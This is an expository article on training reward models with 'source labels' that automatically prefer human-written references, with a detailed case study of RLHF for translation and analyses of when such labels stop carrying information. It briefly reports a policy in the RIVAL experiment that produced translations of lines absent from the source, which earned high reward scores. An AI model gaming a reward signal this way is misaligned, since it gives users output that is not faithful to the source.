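# When human-reference preferences stop being an informative target for reward modelling

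## How a human reference becomes a preference label

Reward modelling trains a language model using comparisons between texts. A judge picks the better of two texts for the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score any text, and the language model then learns to write texts that score well. Judging is slow and costs money, so some developers skip it. They pair a human-written text with a model's output for the same prompt and label the human text as preferred without anyone comparing the two. This shortcut depends on people writing better than the model does.

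Labelling the human translation as preferred is correct in the following example. In Thomas Mofolo's Sesotho novel *Chaka*, the Zulus remember their fallen kingdom and cry, "Di a bela, di a hlweba! Madiba ho pjha a maholo!" One published translation has "They ferment, they curdle! Even great pools dry away!" Google Translate, in April 2022, produced "They're boiling, they're boiling! The springs are big!" Both versions come from the collection in *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (Thai, Karpinska et al., 2022), where a second published translation also has the springs drying up. The machine translation omits the drying up, which is the point of the lament.

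The published translation is a human reference, meaning a text written by a person for a given prompt and kept as an example of good work. The translation and the model's output form a reference pair. A source label always marks the human text as better, solely because a person wrote it. A judged label comes from comparing the two texts.

### From comparisons to scores

A human reference can train a model without any pair at all. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model so that the tokens of the reference become more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a reference $y$ it minimises

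$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for token $y_i$ given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is imitation, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out: the ideal solution reproduces the expert's own distribution of answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had two complaints about it. The objective makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and it pulls the model towards every human demonstration, the poor ones included.

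A preference pair adds something to steer away from. It consists of the prompt, a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. To get from scores to choices, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise comparison:

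$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives the published *Chaka* translation a score of 2.0 and the machine's version 0.5. The score gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so under the model a judge would pick the published version about 82 times in 100. If the scores were equal, the judge would pick each version half the time.

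Training then minimises the logistic loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

With the gap of 1.5, the loss is 0.20 if the published translation is labelled as preferred and 1.70 if the machine translation is. With a gap of zero, the loss is 0.69 either way.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a raw score does not measure absolute quality. The label also does not record how strong the preference is. The loss treats the *Chaka* pair the same way as a pair whose translations differ by one comma, and it cannot represent either pair as a tie.

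### From scores to a policy

The model that is learning to write better is the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is only a rough guide and the policy will find texts that score well for bad reasons. So the objective charges the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, the starting model:

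$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big).$$

Papers usually call this frozen copy the reference model, a name unrelated to human references. The second term, the KL penalty, is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ over the texts the policy generates. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

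For a fixed reward the best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula shows how much work $\beta$ does. Take two translations that the starting model would write equally often, with a score gap of 1.5. At $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one about 4.5 times as often as the other. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 3.3 million. A modest gap in the reward model can become a near-certainty in the policy, which is why it matters a good deal whether the gap stands for anything real.

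Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the closed form also runs backwards. Solving it for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one text's score is subtracted from the other's. What remains can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss, and the separate reward model disappears:

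$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred text by 10 and lowered that of the rejected text by 5, the implied score gap is 1.5, which again gives a probability of 0.82.

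Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text. The update is largest where the policy's implied scores rank the rejected text above the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. With source labels, the human's text is always preferred and a model's text, often the policy's own, is always rejected. DPO does not discount a pair whose label is wrong, and if the policy's implied scores favour the better text, the update towards the worse text is larger.

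### What a label costs and what it asserts

The early RLHF work on summaries had human references but still paid people for judgments. For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues drew candidate summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the poster's own summary. Labelers then picked the better of two, so the human summary won a comparison only when a labeler preferred it. To get usable judgments, the researchers recruited labelers through a freelancing platform and two labelling firms, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. Even so, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

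Prices vary with the length of the texts and the skill of the judge. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a contract of around $500,000 with a data vendor as small. Lambert puts human preference data in 2026 at $1 or more per comparison, sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison for the annotators' labour alone. At the low end, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 for trained annotators who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on a pair. Hard material takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, just to choose between two long answers to a difficult query. Translation is harder still, because the judge has to read both languages well. Thai and colleagues paid professional literary translators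 $200 each for 50 comparisons with short written reasons, or $4 a pair.

A source label needs none of these people, but somebody must still find the human texts and match them to their prompts, and a model must produce the other half of each pair. For the *Chaka* collection, translating about 121,000 paragraphs with Google Translate cost about $900, or less than a cent each.

That saving looked large next to $4, but it looks much smaller next to the price of an AI judge's verdict, which Lambert puts at under a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* reports a cost of one to two cents per pair, including generating the conversations. An AI verdict is still a judged label, since a judge compared the texts. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data is consistent but systematically biased.

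The two labels also mean different things. A judged label means that a particular judge, following particular instructions, preferred one text to the other. The preferred text isn't necessarily good, since it may only be less wrong than the other. A source label means that a person wrote one text and a model wrote the other, so using it as a quality label requires the further assumption that the person's text is better.

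A preference label can be sound even when it is assigned from how the pair was made. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and label them without a judge, because the label rests on a check of the answer. The same kind of label is also sound in post-editing, where a translator corrects a machine's draft. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that the correction is a preference "by construction", since the editor saw the machine's text and changed it to improve it. Editors left the draft unchanged in 57% of the English–Russian training examples and 6% of the English–German ones, in effect recording a tie. The translator of a published novel never saw the machine's version, so a label that prefers the human translation because of its source has no comparable support.

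### The assumption behind source labels

The premise is that, for each prompt in the set, a competent judge who compared the human reference with this model's output would prefer the reference. *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) states this openly, but any training run that uses source labels depends on it.

Few people would defend the assumption that the human text is better in every reference pair. In practice, the assumption is looser: the reference win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the human text is in fact better, is high, and the exceptions are scattered rather than concentrated in one kind of text. Under those conditions, a reward model can average over the wrong labels. The win rate depends on both the references and the model that generates the texts they are paired with, so it changes when that model changes, even if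 the references stay the same.

In 2022, there was decent evidence for the premise in literary translation. Thai and colleagues showed translators German, French and Russian paragraphs with two English versions each, without telling them that a machine had produced one. The translators chose the published version 84% of the time, and readers with no access to the original chose it 85% of the time. Nearly half of the translation errors the translators identified were overly literal renderings. The test was small, with one translator per language and 150 paragraphs in all, but the margin was wide. Source labels would have been wrong for about one in six of those pairs. In one such pair, the published translation had "trained European chef" where the original meant a chef educated in Europe, and the translator preferred Google's version.

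For a developer who wanted to label literary pairs automatically in 2022, authorship would also have been a better guide than BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences, or BLONDE, a metric for whole documents. On average, both metrics scored the Google output above the human translations.

The premise was reasonable because the professional was skilled, and human authorship alone never guaranteed skill. Ordinary posters wrote the summaries in the Reddit data, and by 2020 labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the posters' 61% of the time. On a standard set of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human reference summary. Source labels on that set would have trained a reward model to rank the worse summary above a trivial baseline.

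### Better, equally good, impossible to tell apart

When the premise weakens, it is easy to run together three situations that call for different responses.

The human text may be better, as in the *Chaka* pair. This is a claim about quality, and a source label gets it right.

The two texts may also be equally good. On a single pair, that means a careful judge has no preference or that judges split. Over a whole set, it shows up as parity, where the reference wins about half the time once ties are split, so a source label is right about half the time. Individual pairs can still have clear winners, as long as the wins fall evenly on both sides. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports that evaluators preferred its model's summaries to human ones 51.0% of the time, with an uncertainty of 5 points. The same evaluators preferred plain GPT-3's summaries to the human ones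 only 19% of the time.

Finally, it may be impossible to tell which text a person wrote. The evaluators' 51% doesn't measure this, because they might have recognised every machine summary and liked it just as well. Old-fashioned diction, spelling habits or typical sentence length can reveal the author without making the text better or worse, so texts of equal quality can still be told apart. But if nobody and nothing can separate a set of human texts from a model's outputs, the human texts cannot be better on average, because a consistent difference in quality would make them distinguishable.

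Some training methods need only that difference in authorship. Zeng and colleagues describe one called SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which pairs each demonstration with the model's own current output and applies a loss of nearly the same form as DPO's. SPIN aims to bring the model to the level of the demonstrations, so the human text is the target by definition and no one has to claim that it is better. A reward model trained on source labels sees the same kind of data, but its users treat the score as a measure of quality. If the two sides are equally good but distinguishable, that reward model can rank nearly every new pair "correctly", with a low loss and a wide score gap, by learning only to identify the source.

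## A translation experiment in which the assumption failed

In early 2024, Xu and colleagues at Fudan University used source labels to train translation models. Training on books improved the policy. They then scored human translations of United Nations documents against the model's, and the human version scored higher in only half of the French pairs.

### Books

The researchers started with books because professionals translate them, the prose is more complex than most web text, and matching two editions takes less command of the languages than judging which of two translations is better. They collected Chinese and English editions of several books, checked that the chapters corresponded and aligned the paragraphs by hand, which gave them about 60,000 training samples. They added 30,000 sentence-level samples from the academic and fiction parts of the Yiyan corpus, a collection of human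 translations.

The base model was Ultra-LLaMA2-7B, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 further trained on more than 200 billion tokens of Chinese. Supervised fine-tuning used a third of the data. The fine-tuned model then translated the source texts in the other two thirds, and each translation became the rejected half of a reference pair. The reward model and the policy both started as copies of the fine-tuned model. The policy was then trained with reinforcement learning to translate the same source texts, with a KL coefficient of 0.02.

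To see whether the policy had improved on its starting model, Xu and colleagues compared the two models' translations on two public test sets: WMT23, from the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation, and FLORES-200, a set of sentences with translations in about 200 languages. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Bilingual native speakers also judged some. From Chinese to English, the results in per cent were:

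| Test set | Judge | Policy better | Tie | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT23 | GPT-4 | 61.5 | 4.7 | 33.8 |
| WMT23 | People | 38.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| FLORES | GPT-4 | 50.3 | 8.0 | 41.7 |
| FLORES | People | 56.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 |

They report gains from English to Chinese as well.

The policy leads in all four rows, but only narrowly in the human judgments on WMT23. Xu and colleagues don't give the size of their tests. The human percentages are all even numbers, which would fit 50 sentences per test. If so, the policy won 19 comparisons and lost 16 on WMT23. GPT-4 and the human judges also disagree about which test showed the larger improvement. GPT-4 put the policy 28 points ahead on WMT23 and 9 on FLORES, while the human judges put it 6 points ahead on WMT23 and 30 on FLORES. This disagreement is relevant to the United Nations experiment, where GPT-4 was the only judge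 that had no part in making the labels.

In one printed example, running a marathon was "a piece of cake" in the source sentence. The starting model translated this into Chinese literally, as "as easy as eating cake", while the policy used a Chinese idiom, *xiaocai yidie*, literally a small dish of food. In another example, the starting model shortened "the pharmaceutical compound acetylsalicylic acid, commonly known as aspirin" to "aspirin", and the policy kept the chemical name. The literary translators in Thai and colleagues' study often marked over-literal wording like "as easy as eating cake" as an error in Google's output. Good human translators rarely make that mistake, so a source label can teach a reward model to penalise it.

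Xu and colleagues did not measure how often the book translations were better than the model's. The evidence that the assumption held for books is indirect: professionals translated the books, and training on the labels produced a better policy.

### The same books with a weaker base model

The method stopped working when the researchers changed the base model. They repeated the English-to-Chinese experiment with the same data and training, but used the original LLaMA 2, which had learned mostly from English text. The policy's win rate against its starting model dropped sharply, and human judges now preferred the starting model.

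This is surprising because the original LLaMA 2 translated worse to begin with, so the human translations were further ahead of it, and a wider difference ought to be easier to learn. Xu and colleagues concluded that the reward model, which shared the weaker base, did not know enough Chinese to recognize what made the human translations better.

That may be right, but the reward model may instead have learned source cues, which are features that give away the author but have no bearing on quality. A weak model's output can be easy to recognise from such cues. Xu and colleagues report no accuracy figures for their reward models, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

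A later experiment makes the second one easier to believe. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to rank GPT-4o's English translations of Chinese video subtitles above those of a 7-billion-parameter model. It agreed with the labels on 99.5% of pairs. But the policy they then trained on it sometimes "translated" lines that did not exist in the source, received high scores for them, and ended up worse than a model trained to imitate GPT-4o's translations. The reward model was a poor guide to quality even though it separated the two sources almost perfectly. Li and colleagues attribute this to drift: the reward model had seen only the original 7-billion-parameter model's mistakes, and the policy soon made different ones. The experiment did not test human references, since the preferred texts came from GPT-4o, or parity, since GPT-4o's translations were clearly better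 by the researchers' own measures.

### United Nations documents

For the second experiment, Xu and colleagues used the United Nations Parallel Corpus, which contains human translations of official documents. They took about 60,000 English sentences of at least 30 words for translation into each of five languages (French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Arabic). They used around three quarters for fine-tuning, which left roughly 15,000 reference pairs per language.

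The United Nations documents come from a narrow domain and have little of the complex structure or rhetoric of the books. The model had also just been trained on some 45,000 United Nations sentences per language before its output was compared with human translations of similar text. A model trained this way can come close to the human standard on such text without being a good translator in general. This model was small even for its time and far weaker than today's models.

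Xu and colleagues compared the human and model translations in each pair using COMET, a neural metric whose scores correlate well with human ratings of translations. They used a reference-free version, which scores a translation against the source text without a human reference. The human translation scored higher than the model's in 50% of the French pairs and 54% of the Spanish pairs. They concluded that the assumption of human superiority no longer held for this data.

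But COMET makes mistakes, and random mistakes pull any win rate towards one half. Suppose the human translation were really better in 70% of pairs and the metric picked the better text only 60% of the time. The measured win rate would be

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54,$$

which is the Spanish figure. So the percentages alone do not establish parity.

The researchers then discarded the half of the pairs with the smallest score gaps, hoping to keep those with a clear winner. In French and Spanish, the model's translation still won nearly half of the remaining pairs. This result is consistent with parity, because the filter removes narrow wins on both sides. If random error had been hiding a large human advantage, the human translations should have won a larger share of the remaining pairs, because small errors can't reverse a wide gap. Random error therefore looks like a poor explanation,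 which leaves either real parity or a consistent bias in COMET towards the model's style. Human judges could have distinguished between the two, but none compared these pairs.

Xu and colleagues stopped using the source labels because nearly half appeared to be wrong even after filtering. Instead, they labelled the text with the higher COMET score in each remaining pair as preferred, regardless of its source. They had reason to worry about wrong labels, since *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which shares several authors with the translation study, had found that a reward model needs a substantial amount of good data to overcome the harm from incorrect preferences.

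The new labels were judged labels, assigned by an automatic metric. For the United Nations data, Xu and colleagues report results only for policies trained on pairs that they had already filtered and relabelled, so the experiment can't show how much damage the source labels would have done.

### Results in five languages

The table gives the percentage of test sentences on which the policy's translation was better, followed by the percentage on which the starting model's was better. The rest were ties.

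| From English to | COMET, WMT23 | GPT-4, WMT23 | GPT-4, FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 54.4 – 41.6 | 43.0 – 51.0 | 41.7 – 49.5 |
| Spanish | 50.6 – 38.6 | 43.9 – 43.2 | 39.6 – 37.8 |
| Russian | 51.6 – 45.0 | 49.0 – 46.2 | 47.7 – 45.5 |
| Chinese | 63.4 – 32.6 | 55.2 – 39.5 | 58.7 – 34.7 |
| Arabic | 55.0 – 45.0 | 53.4 – 44.7 | 55.2 – 41.6 |

The policy's COMET scores improved in every language, on both FLORES and WMT23. Xu and colleagues give this little weight because COMET had supplied the labels. A policy that had learned only to raise COMET scores would show the same improvement.

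GPT-4's verdicts are more useful. Chinese and Arabic improved on both test sets. Spanish and Russian hardly changed. Their leads are all under three points, too small to distinguish from chance if the tests had about 500 sentences, as the printed figures suggest. In French the policy got worse. Chance could just about produce an eight-point loss on 500 sentences, but French lost by about eight points on both test sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

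Xu and colleagues attribute the French result to how little the human and machine translations differed in the French pairs. They attribute the success in Arabic to distinct differences within pairs, which let the reward model learn preferences that held up outside the training data. The French labels may therefore have reflected little beyond COMET's own tendencies, and the policy followed them.

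This result depends on how reliable GPT-4 is as a judge. GPT-4 was prompted to mark down rigid, word-for-word translation and COMET was not, so some of the disagreement over French could be about style. No human judged any of the five-language runs. On the book data, GPT-4 and the human judges agreed that the policy was better, but their estimates of the size of the improvement differed widely, in some cases by more than the eight-point loss.

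### Whether French had room to improve

The French result may have a simple explanation: the starting model already translated into French about as well as a model of its size could, so further training had nothing to add. Xu and colleagues ran another experiment that tests this, although they designed it to find out whether preferences learned in one language carry over to others. They trained a policy with RLHF only on translation from English to Chinese and tested it on the other four languages, and did the same with Arabic. The figures again give the policy's percentage first.

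| Tested on | Trained on Chinese: COMET | Trained on Chinese: GPT-4 | Trained on Arabic: COMET | Trained on Arabic: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 61.0 – 39.0 | 54.0 – 44.3 | 59.0 – 41.0 | 51.0 – 45.8 |
| Spanish | 59.0 – 41.0 | 49.3 – 44.8 | 49.5 – 50.5 | 45.8 – 46.5 |
| Russian | 52.5 – 47.5 | 56.3 – 41.8 | 56.5 – 43.5 | 53.3 – 45.5 |
| Chinese | – | – | 42.0 – 58.0 | 48.5 – 48.5 |
| Arabic | 58.0 – 42.0 | 56.3 – 35.5 | – | – |

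The policy trained only on Chinese improved in French by both measures, as did the one trained only on Arabic, by a smaller margin. As judged by GPT-4, the policy trained on French preference pairs was eight points behind its starting model in French, while the one trained on Chinese pairs was about ten points ahead. It therefore seems unlikely that French had no room left to improve, and more likely that the French pairs were at fault.

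These tests were smaller, and the figures fit about 200 sentences per language. A ten-point lead on 200 sentences could be luck. The swing of nearly 18 points between the two ways of training is harder to dismiss, at roughly twice its standard error, though it would be good to see someone repeat it. It also helps that GPT-4 preferred the Chinese-trained policy in all four of the other languages. (The Spanish row has a flaw: with its 3% of ties, GPT-4's verdicts there add up to only 97%.)

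Transfer between languages was not generally reliable. The policy trained on Arabic gained nothing in Spanish, and in Chinese it tied according to GPT-4 and lost by 16 points according to COMET. The Chinese result therefore shows that French could improve, but it only modestly supports the researchers' further suggestion that a developer without good pairs in one language should train on another.

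### Reward model skill and the quality gap

The remaining possible cause is the reward model's knowledge of French. The experiment with the original LLaMA 2 had already suggested that a reward model needs to know the target language well. In these experiments, that knowledge is confounded with the quality gap, because the policy and the reward model both start from the same fine-tuned model. If that model is weak in a language, its translations fall further behind the human ones, which makes the pairs clearer, but the reward model also has a poorer grasp of how they differ.

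The Chinese result doesn't help separate the two explanations, because the base model had been trained on an extra 200 billion tokens of Chinese. Xu and colleagues attribute that result to the reward model's strength in the language. The Arabic result is more informative. They describe no comparable extra training in Arabic, and they attribute the result to the large difference in quality between the two translations in each pair. If poor language skill were the main obstacle, Arabic should have been at least as hard as French, unless the base model knew Arabic better. That seems unlikely, since it had learned mostly from English and Chinese.

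The rise in the French policy's COMET score also suggests that the reward model could process French well enough to learn the labels it was trained on. But the policy trained only on Chinese weakens this evidence, because its COMET score in French rose more without any French labels.

The contrast between the books and the United Nations documents is harder to interpret than the contrast among the five languages. The book experiment used mostly paragraphs, while the United Nations experiment used single sentences. After filtering, the United Nations pairs numbered perhaps 7,500 per language, against tens of thousands for the books. The labels came from authorship in one case and from COMET in the other. The prompts also differed. In the five-language runs, the reward model was trained on United Nations sentences, but the policy was then trained on English book text from the web, where what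 the reward model had learned may not have applied. Any of these differences could have made the United Nations experiment harder. The five languages at least shared the same procedure, so the French failure beside the Arabic success is better evidence about the pairs than the book results are.

A French dataset with a wide quality gap would resolve much of this uncertainty. If the same base model improved in French after training on published novels, the problem would be the United Nations pairs rather than the reward model's ability in French. Xu and colleagues could not make that comparison because the cost of aligning books limited them to English and Chinese.

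## Why the signal fades as the model catches up

Xu and colleagues stopped using source labels for the United Nations documents because the human translation no longer won often enough. But even two sets of reference pairs with the same win rate can produce very different reward models, depending on how easy it is to recognise the model's texts.

### What knowing the author is worth

Suppose someone has to say which text of a reference pair is better without reading either. They can only guess, and their uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Then they learn which text a person wrote. If the human text is better with probability $p$, the uncertainty that remains is the entropy

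$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

so knowing the author was worth $1 - H(p)$ bits.

That comes to 0.53 bit at a win rate of 90% and 0.37 bit at 84%, the rate at which the translators in Thai and colleagues' 2022 study chose the published version. It drops to 0.19 bit at 75%, 0.005 at 54%, and zero at 50%.

The information in a source label falls much faster than the human win rate $p$. Near one half it is roughly $2.9\,(p - \tfrac12)^2$, so halving the gap between $p$ and one half leaves a quarter of the information. A label carries about 115 times as much information at a 90% win rate as at 54%.

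For comparison, a judge that is right 77% of the time provides 0.22 bit per verdict. At a win rate of 54%, it takes nearly 50 source labels to provide as much, and each needs its own prompt, human text and model output. Collecting those labels is hard to justify when AI verdicts cost so little, provided the judge is reasonably accurate.

The 54% win rate for the Spanish pairs is COMET's estimate. If the true rate was 70% and COMET mismeasured it, a source label for those pairs carried 0.12 bit, about 26 times as much as at 54%. Close to parity, an error of a few points in the measured win rate therefore greatly changes the estimated information in a label.

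When labelers prefer the human reference less than half the time, authorship again helps predict their choice, but assuming that the human text is better will be wrong more often than right. Labelers preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' model to the Reddit posters' 61% of the time, so knowing which summary the model wrote gave about 0.04 bit of information about the preference, but only to someone who knew that labelers tended to favor the model.

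An overall win rate can also hide differences between types of text. Suppose readers prefer the human text in 90% of legal comparisons and in 10% of an equal number of news comparisons. The overall rate is 50%, so authorship alone gives no information about which text is preferred, but authorship and text type together give 0.53 bit per comparison. Source labels don't capture this pattern, because they mark the human text as better in both halves.

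### When nothing separates the two texts

A reward model takes the texts as input, so it may learn more or less than it would from knowing only who wrote each one. In the simplest case, the model's text $y_m$ and the human's text $y_h$ come from the same distribution for each prompt $x$. The score gap $D = r(x,y_h) - r(x,y_m)$ then averages zero for any scoring rule $r$.

The logistic loss on a pair is $\ell(D) = \ln(1 + e^{-D})$, which is a convex curve. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average:

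$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(D)] \;\ge\; \ell(\mathbb{E}[D]) = \ell(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693.$$

A reward model that gives every text the same score has $D = 0$ on every pair, so it reaches this minimum. Because the curve is strictly convex, any reward model that gives different scores to different texts for the same prompt does worse.

Suppose a reward model correctly puts a gap of 1.5 between the better and the worse text of each pair, and the human text is better in half the pairs. Its loss on source labels is 0.20 when the human text is better and 1.70 when it is worse, which averages 0.95. Training on those labels would lower the loss by shrinking the gaps, so a reward model that started with some knowledge of quality would lose it.

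The same mathematics appeared earlier in work on generative adversarial networks, where one network produces samples, usually images, and a second, the critic, learns to tell them from real ones. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) proposed scoring a real sample against a generated one, which is exactly what a reward model does with source labels when both use the usual logistic loss. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) interprets the resulting probability as the chance that the real sample is more realistic than the generated one. For text, realistic means human-written, and human-written text isn't necessarily good.

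*On Relativistic f-Divergences* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2019) proves the bound for this loss and also its converse, that if the two distributions differ at all, some scoring rule achieves a loss below ln 2. The proof constructs such a rule by choosing a group of texts that people produce more often than the model does and giving every text in the group a small bonus.

Suppose 60% of the human texts and 40% of the model's contain a semicolon. If semicolons occur independently in the two texts of a pair, only the human text has one in 36% of pairs, and only the model's has one in 16%. A bonus of 0.81 for containing a semicolon then lowers the loss to 0.654. The reward model now does better than chance on the loss, the only measure that training uses, because it has learned to score texts with semicolons higher.

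The bound applies to new pairs, since a large reward model can push its loss on the training pairs below 0.693 by memorising them. A loss stuck near 0.693 on pairs kept out of training shows that training has failed. The texts may be indistinguishable, or the reward model may be too weak to notice the differences.

### When quality is equal but authorship shows

The semicolon example already has the ingredients of a worse failure, in which the loss falls a long way and the reward model knows nothing about quality. A reward with two features is enough to show how it happens. Let

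$$r = w_q\, q + w_s\, s,$$

where $q$ measures quality and $s$ measures some habit of style that has no bearing on quality. Write $\Delta q$ and $\Delta s$ for the human text's value minus the model's. The score gap is $g = w_q \Delta q + w_s \Delta s$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_q} = -\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(g))\,\Delta q\big], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s} = -\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(g))\,\Delta s\big].$$

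Both weights start at zero, so $\sigma(g) = \tfrac12$ for every pair. Training moves against the gradient, so the first push on each weight is half that feature's average gap. The formula treats the two features identically, so style gets the larger push if the human texts lead by more on style than on quality.

Suppose that the quality and style gaps vary from pair to pair along independent bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average style gap stays at 1.5 while the model catches up on quality. Training then minimizes the loss by setting each weight to twice its feature's average gap, which gives the following results.

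| Reference win rate | Quality weight | Style weight | Agreement with source labels | Loss | Picks the better of two policy outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.56 | 3.00 | 98% | 0.06 | 73% |
| 75% | 1.35 | 3.00 | 95% | 0.13 | 63% |
| 54% | 0.20 | 3.00 | 93% | 0.17 | 52% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 3.00 | 93% | 0.17 | 50% |

The last column shows how well the reward model chooses between two texts by the same author, which is what matters for training a policy. It assumes that the gaps between two policy outputs vary as much as before but average zero. At parity the reward model is guessing on these pairs, yet it agrees with 93% of the source labels, and its loss of 0.17 is far below 0.693. A developer who watched only those two numbers would see a small decline from the first row to the last and would probably not worry.

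The policy would then learn the style. With a style weight of 3, an output with half a unit more of the human habit scores 1.5 higher, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the KL penalty does little to keep the policy from shifting toward such outputs.

A larger dataset doesn't help. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, split the features in the same way for DPO and describe two sources of reliance on style. The style gap may favour the winner on average, as it does here. Style may also correlate with quality and pick up some of its predictive value. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so more pairs from it reproduce them. Zhao makes the related point that the choice of rejected texts determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. With source labels, the rejected text always comes from a model.

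Correlation between the two features can make the problem worse than the table shows. Suppose that, among texts by the same kind of author, the better ones tend to have more of the style habit, so that the two gaps have a correlation of 0.3. At parity the best quality weight is then about −1, so the reward model penalises quality. This happens because the model's texts usually have less of the habit, and those that have a lot of it tend to be its best ones. If two texts have equally human style, the better one is therefore more likely to be the model's, and its source label is "rejected".

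A reward model can also learn style instead of quality while people still write better than the model being trained. The gradient contains the factor $1 - \sigma(g)$, which falls from one half at the start to about 0.05 when the score gap $g$ reaches 3. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that the gradient of this loss has mostly vanished by a gap of 2 or 3. If every human text in a set has curly quotation marks and every model text has straight ones, a reward model can reach that gap on every pair from the punctuation alone. The human texts may also be much better, but the remaining gradient is too small to teach the reward model much about that difference.

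Real reward models have thousands of features rather than two, and none is labelled as quality. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same tendency in ordinary preference data: if most of the preferred answers are detailed or polite, Bradley–Terry training may raise the weight of detail or politeness even for prompts where neither matters. Source labels are more vulnerable to this because any habit that distinguishes human writing from the model's distinguishes preferred from rejected texts equally well.

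### Whether near-ties are the best comparisons

There is a reasonable argument for the opposite view, that pairs close to parity are the ones worth having. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the example of chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player because everyone knows who will win. A game between near-equals reveals more.

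The formal version uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation can pin down an unknown quantity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers the first text with probability $\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the true score gap. The Fisher information in one verdict is

$$I(g) = \sigma(g)\,\big(1 - \sigma(g)\big).$$

The information a verdict gives about the score gap is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the preference probability. This is 0.25 at a gap of zero, 0.15 at a gap of 1.5 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, so a verdict between equally scored texts is about five times as informative as one at a gap of 3. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a bound on the error in an estimated score gap. The bound has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, so it grows without limit as one text becomes certain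 to win, and the paper recommends comparing texts that are fairly close in reward.

For a linear reward, Shen and colleagues show that the information in a pair depends on how much the features of the two texts differ, as well as on how close the predicted preference is to one half. A reward model therefore learns almost nothing from comparing two nearly identical texts. In their experiments with three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, choosing pairs for both properties worked better than choosing those with predicted probabilities nearest one half. Near-tied reference pairs might still be informative, because a human translation and a machine translation can be equally good but quite different.

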